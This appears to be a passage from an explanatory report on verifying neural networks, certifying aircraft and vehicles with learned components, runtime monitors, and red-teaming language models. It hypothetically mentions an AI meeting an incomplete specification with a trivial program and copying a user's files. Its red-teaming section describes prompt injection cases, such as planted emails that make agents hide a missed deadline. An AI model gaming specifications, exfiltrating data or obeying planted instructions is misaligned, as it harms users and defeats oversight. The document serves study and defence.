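Training a network to withstand changes of 8 steps instead of 2 lowers its ordinary accuracy from about 84% to 57%, and only about a third of the images then get a guarantee. The wider CIFAR-10 network may be more robust than its certified accuracy suggests. If every case the verifier left unanswered were in the network's favour, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, so the verifier's slowness is now part of the problem.

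The proofs also cover only the 10,000 test images. The share of new images that would get a guarantee is an estimate from this sample, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, the same as for any other held-out test of that size.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* works on networks that are too large for these methods, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each one with the original network, and returns the most common label.

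Suppose the noise on every colour value follows a bell curve with spread σ, and a fraction p of all possible noisy copies gets the label "stop sign". An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the fraction can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. The label cannot change while this fraction is above one half, which means while

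d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the developer estimates it. Suppose the developer picks "stop sign" as the likely label from a small batch of copies, and the network then gives all 299 fresh copies that label. By the calculation behind the rule of three, p is at least 99% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, no change smaller than about 1.16 can alter the answer. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a VGG-16 image, a change of that size would shift each value by less than one of its 255 steps.

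The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. But the guarantee has up to a 5% chance of being wrong for each image, and it covers the noisy classifier instead of the original network. Each answer also takes hundreds of runs of the network. The guaranteed distance is large only if the network can still recognise noisy images. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer other statistical guarantees.

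### What has no formula

Robustness is a popular property to prove because it is easy to write down. The network must give the same label to every image whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like, because the network's label for the original image serves as the reference.

For the same reason, a network can be robust and still wrong. The fridge alarm stays silent at every temperature from 2 to 10 °C. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that the alarm's answer at 9 °C would stay the same if the temperature changed by up to 0.9 degrees, even though the vaccine would spoil at 9 °C.

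The ACAS Xu networks had better specifications because engineers already had the table that the networks replaced. A language model has no such table, and no formula separates harmful token sequences from the rest, because harm depends on who reads the output and what the reader does next.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how far current methods reach. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier has to prove that the network correctly classifies every list inside a box drawn around the lists for reworded versions of one sentence. The proof covers the small network, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.

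### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

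Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice given by collision-avoidance networks, but they did not prove that the aircraft would miss each other. To prove that, a verifier would also need equations for how aircraft move and a minimum distance to keep between them. Katz and colleagues suggested combining these with network verification as future work.

Small versions already exist, such as the competition's cersyve benchmark, in which verifiers must prove that a controller keeps a system within a set of safe states. The network they check includes the system's equations. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables. In another benchmark, a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion replaces the equations, so the proof applies only to that approximation.

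Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

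Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would lack accurate data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, noting that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does and that some proofs would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

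The 2024 paper anticipates part of this. Its guarantees can be absolute proofs or upper limits on the probability of harm. The world model can be a range of models, and it should err towards allowing more outcomes than are possible. Where harm is hard to define, developers could use several specifications at once, or a definition that fits one setting.

These answers work well for aircraft, where the physics is well known and most of the uncertainty is in measurement, but less well for biology. Using a range of models helps only if one of them is close to the truth. If a model allows every outcome that nobody can rule out, almost no action can be proved safe.

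### What became of the British programme

Dalrymple directed a programme along these lines at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Under the original plan, ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that blocks any AI decision lacking a mathematical guarantee.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning for this. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His successor Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Her plan moves the £18 million for machine learning to proof tools, and she concedes that timely international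 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now has £59 million and will run until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The tools still cover neural controllers, but the programme now focuses mainly on verifying the code that AI produces rather than the AI itself.

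### Proofs that AI systems write

The new target has better prospects because a small program called a *kernel* checks every step of a proof, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if an unreliable AI wrote it. If the AI makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the attempt and the AI can try again. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case.

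AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs. Ammann's reading list includes a paper published in *Nature* in November 2025 on a system that writes formal proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiad. AI systems have improved just as quickly at writing code. She cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The rewritten code had no formal proof, and Ammann worries that checking code has not kept up with writing it.

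Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code over two months, was the runner-up in the 2026 competition. It scored within 3% of the winner and had no wrong answers on record. This is strong evidence that AI can write verification tools, though nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

There is also good evidence that formally verified software resists attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even on a helicopter that carried people. The effort needed to prove software correct has always grown steeply with its size, and ARIA's projects will show whether AI changes that for software in everyday use.

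A proof about a program that an AI wrote does not verify the AI. An AI could meet the incomplete specification {x ≥ 0} … {y ≥ 1} with the program y := 1, and the kernel would accept the proof. For this reason, Ammann expects people to spend more of their time auditing specifications and assumptions, with AI helping to find surprising cases. The proof also would not reveal what else the AI did while writing the program, such as copying the user's files to another machine.

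*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of provable limits on AI, describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network. This works well for addition, but doing the same for a pedestrian detector or a chatbot would require extracting a program whose correct behaviour people can specify.

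*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. In Ammann's plan, how much the programme can gain from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and she lists whether they will stay steerable until 2030 among the questions ARIA still has to answer.

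## Certifying aircraft and vehicles that contain learned components

Aviation authorities regularly approve flight software without a formal proof that the whole program is correct. They rely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and tested it. Much of this evidence does not exist for a *learned component*, a trained model that forms part of a larger engineered system. Regulators have spent most of the 2020s deciding what to ask for instead.

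*Certification* is formal acceptance of a product by an authority or against a standard. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published together in 2011.

### From requirement to code to test

Engineers first assess how bad the result could be if the software failed. That severity determines the software's level and how much evidence they need.

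| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | every condition in every decision, shown to matter on its own |
| B | hazardous | every decision, both ways |
| C | major | every statement |
| D | minor | no minimum |

The developers turn the system's requirements into software requirements and refine them until a programmer can write code from them without further information. Each piece of code must trace to a requirement, and each requirement to code. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some part never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

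The rule for level A is called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Suppose a warning horn must sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, or if the pilot presses a test button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Gear up | Below 500 feet | Button pressed | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | sounds |
| no | yes | no | silent |
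| yes | no | no | silent |
| yes | no | yes | sounds |

The first two rows differ only in the gear, so the gear can change the outcome by itself. The first and third rows differ only in height, and the last two differ only in the button.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The fridge alarm with two neurons shows the problem. A programmer would meet its requirement with one line, "if x < 2 or x > 8, sound the alarm". If the programmer typed 10 instead of 8, a reviewer comparing the line with the requirement would see the mistake.

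The trained version has no such line, and the same code could run a network that recognises runways. The requirement exists only in the training data and, if training went well, in the weights. In a network of two neurons, a reviewer could still find the 10. Nobody can find a requirement this way in the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, because no single weight corresponds to one.

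Coverage then stops working as a check. The only decisions in the alarm's code are whether a neuron's sum is above 0 and whether the output is above 0. Between them, tests at 20 °C and 5 °C produce both outcomes of each decision, which satisfies the rule for level A, but the alarm still fails at 9 °C. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, count the loss of this check among the obstacles to certification. They also note that moving a network from the powerful machines that trained it to the small onboard computer where it usually runs can subtly change its answers.

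### NASA's neural networks on an F-15

NASA faced this problem long before any regulator had written guidance. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, it flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks in its flight controls. The networks were meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable, for example after a control surface jammed. Engineers trained the early version's networks on the ground to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamics. A later version kept learning in flight and added corrections to a conventional controller's commands.

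No ground test could cover a network that would change in the air, so the team combined several kinds of evidence. Engineers ran the controller in simulations that included failures. They also analysed mathematically whether the corrections would stay bounded, an analysis that depends on how well the equations describe the aircraft. They limited how far the network could move the controls, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional system. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre developed a monitor that estimated in flight how far to trust the network's output. During flight tests, the team imitated damage by holding a tail surface fixed.

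The limits and the switch did not depend on anyone understanding the network, which made the flights acceptable for an experimental aircraft with a test pilot. An airline would need an automatic version of the switch.

### A monitor that can take over

In *runtime assurance*, a simple, verified monitor checks a complex component's behaviour and switches control to a simple, verified backup before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers can develop the monitor and backup to the full rigour of DO-178C, whatever is inside the learned component. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues worked out the idea in the 1990s for ordinary control software that was too complicated to verify.

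DARPA made such methods part of Assured Autonomy, a programme it announced in 2017. The programme aimed for *continual* assurance, in which developers would gather evidence while designing a system with learned components, monitor the system in operation, and update the argument for its safety as conditions changed.

One of its test problems was an aircraft that taxis by camera. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing, and ordinary software steers accordingly. A team that included Darren Cofer of Collins surrounded the network with several different monitors and with components that software tools had generated from formal specifications. The system stayed safe in the demonstration even when the network had defects. This result was about the monitors and components around the network, and the team had not shown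 that the network itself estimated position correctly.

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, can drift sideways at up to 1 metre a second, and needs 4 seconds to brake to a stop. The monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, which allows 0.1 metres of drift. While the aircraft brakes, its drift falls steadily from 1 metre a second to 0, which adds 2 metres. If the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the monitor must take over when the measured distance from the centreline reaches 10 − 0.1 − 2 − 0.5 = 7.4 metres.

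The guarantee needs four things:

- Someone can write the safety limit as a formula that a simple program can check.
- The monitor's information does not come from the network or from a sensor that can fail together with it.
- The backup can keep the system safe from every state in which it might take over.
- The assumptions about drift, braking and sensors are true.

On a wet runway where braking takes 8 seconds, the aircraft could end up 12 metres from the centreline even though the monitor and the backup worked as designed. Stopping may also be the wrong response if another aircraft is about to land, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop. A monitor with wide margins will often switch to the backup, which loses the benefit of the learned component and may lead people to turn the monitor off.

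The method's main limitation is its need for a formula. A monitor can use a satellite receiver to check distance from a centreline, but to check that a camera has not missed a pedestrian, it needs another way to detect pedestrians and is no longer simple.

### What EASA asks of an applicant

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance for learned components. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. EASA can use the paper as the basis for requirements on a particular project, but the paper is not binding law.

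An applicant has to state the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the component is meant to work. For a network that finds a runway in camera images, these might include distances, approach angles, times of day and visibility. The domain partly replaces the missing specification by defining the conditions in which the network has to recognise a runway, although it does not define what a runway looks like.

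The applicant must then show that the data suit the domain. Under the data objectives described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and verify the data against that definition. They must also document how they got from the raw data to the version of the model they deliver.

For the fridge alarm, this could catch the fault that coverage missed. If the declared domain runs from −10 to 30 °C, a table of the training temperatures, with one row per degree, would show the gap between 8 and 10. Runway images vary in far more ways than temperatures do, and developers can check for gaps only in the kinds of variation they have thought to list.

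EASA calls the evidence about training *learning assurance*. It is meant to justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and generalizes well enough. These are the objectives that bear most directly on the finished model's behaviour:

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set the requirements for training, including acceptable levels of error and stability, and confirm that the model does not learn in operation |
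| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data and pass the result to the safety assessment |
| LM-10 | Test the model against its requirements, and show that the test cases cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | Analyse how much the trained model depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verify that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the model anywhere in its domain |
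| LM-13 | Test adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs |
| LM-14 | Check the bounds from LM-04 against the test data |

LM-10 keeps the half of the DO-178C chain that links requirements to tests, while the objectives on data and training replace the half that linked requirements to code. Proof plays a small part. EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, such as checking whether an answer stays the same for inputs close to a given one.

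Under LM-02, the version of NASA's F-15 controller that learned in flight could not qualify. EASA also said that it would at first reject learned components at the two highest levels, A and B. An applicant cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. This limits how much a developer could gain by putting a monitor around the network.

### How to supply a generalization bound

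LM-04 takes up the learning theory of the 1970s almost directly. EASA prints a bound based on the VC dimension d, in which N is the number of training examples and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong:

gap between training error and true error < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Suppose a family of models has a VC dimension of 10,000, which is small for a neural network, and the applicant wants a gap of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 1.2 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

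It therefore accepts bounds that are computed from test data and do not depend on the model's complexity, citing Kawaguchi and colleagues. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same one-point margin with about 15,000 held-out examples. In practice, an applicant can meet the requirement for a generalization bound with a large, well-run test.

EASA adds that developers may need a new, independent test set if poor test results lead them to change the data or the training. An applicant who derives the bound from the test data gains little by checking it against the same data under LM-14, unless they have held back part of the data for the check.

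A one-point margin is far larger than the failure rates that aviation allows for critical systems. It also holds only if the test examples resemble those the aircraft will meet. EASA therefore managed a research project, MLEAP, on how to show that data are representative, and on generalization and robustness.

### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual products. Its 2024 roadmap advises companies to work within existing rules, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and distinguish *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing during use. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design the system remain responsible for it.

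According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an early case was a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slower algorithm with a compact neural network, and deliberately chose a level D function. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would meet the rules and recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, which the FAA uses for questions that existing guidance does not answer.

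Although the network was only one part of the software, the FAA did not relax its requirements for it. The case shows that the FAA can approve a neural network under existing rules. But the pilot is free to ignore this network's advice, and a conventional algorithm already existed for the same job. Neither is true of a network that detects obstacles in camera images.

### The rules in late 2026

No authority had a complete set of final rules by September 2026. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA wants the framework to cover the areas of aviation named in the Act first and others later. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) lists only the first notice in an account of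 its recent work for a September 2026 conference.

EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. Issue 02, which requires quantified bounds, remains the last edition EASA has completed. In September EASA suggested that other authorities ask applicants how they had verified a model's generalization and robustness, without prescribing a method.

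A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning as drafts due by the end of June 2027.

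In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

### Standards for road vehicles

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a design before sale. Industry standards therefore matter more for cars than for aircraft.

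The older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic parts. But a learned component can cause a crash while everything works as designed, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call such causes *functional insufficiencies*, which include performance limits and incomplete specifications. Under ISO 21448 (2022), which addresses them, engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. They remove known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road testing. Nobody can list the unknown hazards that remain, so the developer must argue that they are rare enough.

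ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI, with guidance on requirements, data and monitoring in use. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to whole autonomous products. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, and lists the subjects the argument must address, but it sets no pass mark or required mileage.

The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) guides developers through building that argument for a learned component. For a car that must stop for people at a crossing, its six stages could look like this:

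1. **Scope.** State the component's role in the car and the safety requirement it inherits, which is to detect people on the crossing in time to stop.
2. **Requirements.** Turn this into something measurable, such as finding a person at 50 metres in at least one of ten consecutive images.
3. **Data.** Specify, collect and check data that cover the relevant people, weather and light.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and record the choices made.
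5. **Verification.** Test the model on data that the training team has not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Integrate the model into the car and check that the assumptions hold there.

Developers can easily get the model's requirement wrong when they derive it from the car's, because the model's misses may not be independent. If the model misses a person in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it misses the person in all ten images once in 10 billion times. But the images show the same person in the same light, so a model that cannot recognise people in dark coats at night will probably miss such a person in every image. The true rate of missing a person in all ten images could then be close to one in ten. Developers can find this out only by testing on sequences of images.

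### Crash records of a driverless service

Once a driverless service is operating, its crash record can be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison of its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January of that year, with a human benchmark for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

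The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury than the benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it has limits. The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The benchmark is based on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report its own crashes to a federal regulator. The study did not test whether deaths were rarer, a claim that would need 275 million miles without a death, about five times the study's mileage. The miles also combine successive versions of the software, and are weak evidence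 of how the cars would perform in cities or weather they had not yet encountered.

### Evidence about the process or about the behaviour

DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic system failure should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software to that standard. Authorities instead accept software developed through a disciplined process. They now disagree about whether a similar process is enough for a trained model.

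The committee behind ED-324 mostly extends the old approach, setting objectives for requirements, data and training that become stricter as the possible harm grows. In its presentation, the committee also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds, so the process includes testing. The FAA has objected that the draft focuses too much on development and too little on the deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for that model and show that it meets them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the requirements would cover precision, behaviour inside and outside the domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

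Bensalem and colleagues explain why a careful development process may not justify the same confidence in a trained model as in a conventional program. Such a process can make it plausible that a conventional program has no serious faults, and so will not fail however long it flies. Failures in trained models are too easy to find for anyone to believe this of them. A better process may lower a model's error rate without making it zero. They propose working out statistical guarantees for the learned component and using them to derive guarantees for the whole system, though they present this as a research programme and not a finished method.

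The FAA seems right that evidence about the process cannot replace measurements of the deployed model. The level at which ED-324 stops also fits this view, though the committee may have chosen it for other reasons. The rules for large aeroplanes allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 test units could complete in about four months. The limit for hazardous failures is about one in 10 million hours, which the same 100 units would need 34 years to demonstrate.

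Measurements of a model also need to be supported by evidence about its development process. An inspector cannot tell from the finished network whether a held-out test met the conditions its bound depends on. The inspector has to rely on records of how the developers collected and separated their data.

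## Red-teaming language models

Unlike a network that finds runways, a general-purpose language model has no fixed conditions of use, because its users may type anything. They may ask for a recipe or help with a lawsuit, or try to persuade the model to explain how to build a bomb. Because developers have no full specification to derive tests from, they use people or programs to look for conversations that go wrong, a practice they call *red-teaming*.

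In *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar trace the term "red team" to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security then borrowed the term for people who, with an organisation's permission, try to break into its systems as a real intruder would. An intruder either gets in or does not, but it is much less clear what it means to "break" a language model, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2025.

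### One exercise, step by step

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. Later teams have varied every part of it, but the sequence is typical:

1. Choose the harms to look for. Anthropic left this fairly open, giving its attackers a short list of example topics and asking them to make the model "behave badly".
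2. Recruit the attackers. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of whom earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations.
3. Record every attempt. Each attacker wrote down a plan and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the attacker picked the more harmful one.
4. Grade the replies. Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4.
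5. Retrain the model. The choices between pairs of replies taught a second model to score how harmless a reply is. The researchers then trained the chatbot by trial and error to earn high scores.
6. Attack the retrained model and start again.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model. The second was first given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 replies and offered only the two that scored as least harmful. The fourth was the retrained model from step 5.

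Showing a model good examples did not make it harder to attack. The version that chose from 16 replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it gave evasive answers. The retrained models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference for the others.

The finding about size is weaker than it looks because it appears in the harmlessness scores, which the retrained models had learned to maximise, but not in the attackers' own ratings. Those ratings are also unreliable. Three reviewers regraded 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and with the attackers was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when they only had to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

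The attackers also left large gaps in what they tested. About 50 of them made 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by filling in different words in one template for insults. The models had been trained on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally found a type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the space of possible harms is "unknown and unbounded".

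### Models that attack models

A few months earlier, researchers at DeepMind had replaced the human attackers with a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), one model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a third model flagged offensive replies. The first model's prompt was only the start of a list, "List of questions to ask someone". From this prompt, the model wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

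Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by rewarding it for offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", such as what someone would do if they were invisible, so most of its attacks exploited the same weakness. Only 2.3% of the untrained attacker's questions were offensive in themselves, compared with 36% of those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project. This made it better suited to finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies. Anything offensive that the third model missed counted as safe.

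Developers now use automated attackers on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it abandons its user's task and does something harmful. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the models defending against it for resisting them and finishing their tasks. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

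GPT-Red broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, while human attackers broke it in 13%. One kind of attack that GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that only 0.05% of one class of GPT-Red's attacks succeed against GPT-5.6. These are the company's own figures, and the GPT-5.6 figures come from tests against the attacker it trained with. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed.

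A model trained against many attacks can end up training against the same few in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two published attack tools. One collected 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was successfully attacked in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy in 11. With only 40 tasks, chance could affect these results, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that both tools reused tricks that had worked and met their requirements for variety by changing the wording.

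### From GPT-4 to routine practice

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to attack early versions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that in exercises like this one, specialists had fewer limits on their time than crowdworkers. OpenAI used the results of early rounds to decide what to examine next. It published examples of harmful replies but not the full set of attacks.

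Governments took up the idea the same year. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its models before release. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

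By then the practice no longer depended on the order. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor to search for methods that defeat the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers, and it continues testing after release. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 of its own products.

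Government institutes take part in red-teaming but do not run most of the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), help design public competitions and receive the data. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, runs its own competitions. IMDA (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract private data from AI applications, and that simple requests could be enough.

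### Two public competitions

The two largest recent exercises took place on a website run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Both paid prizes to people who made AI agents with tools, such as email or a shopping account, break their rules.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
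| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first competition, attackers could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in something it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct conversation in 5.7%. A session can contain many attempts, so these rates are higher than the ones in the table.

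*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which allowed only planted instructions. In most scenarios, the attack also had to make the agent hide what had happened. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded how well the final reply concealed it.

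Attackers broke every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages in the table are similar for the two events, but they are not directly comparable because the scenarios, rules and attackers all changed, so agents may still have improved.

The risk that such a rate poses to a user depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would break the weakest model 59% of the time and the strongest 5% of the time. A thousand attempts would break the strongest 99% of the time. Real attempts don't fit these assumptions, because attackers learn and some scenarios are much harder than others. But the calculation shows why a success rate needs to be reported with an *attacker budget*, a fixed number of tries.

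In the 2025 study, the organisers collected 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded against some model and measured how many scenarios each model failed after 1, 10 and 100 tries. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one try, and most failed in nearly all of them after ten. These results measure resistance to known attacks, and someone starting from nothing would need more tries.

### What a failed attack shows

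A successful attack proves that a fault exists if graders agree that the result is harmful, because the record contains what the attacker wrote and what the model did. A failed attack proves much less, as Dijkstra said of testing in general, and how much depends on the attacker's skill, effort and access.

Skill made a large difference in a contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the first task and about 34% solved the last. If a company had hired one of the players who failed the last task to test that defence, the player would have reported that it held.

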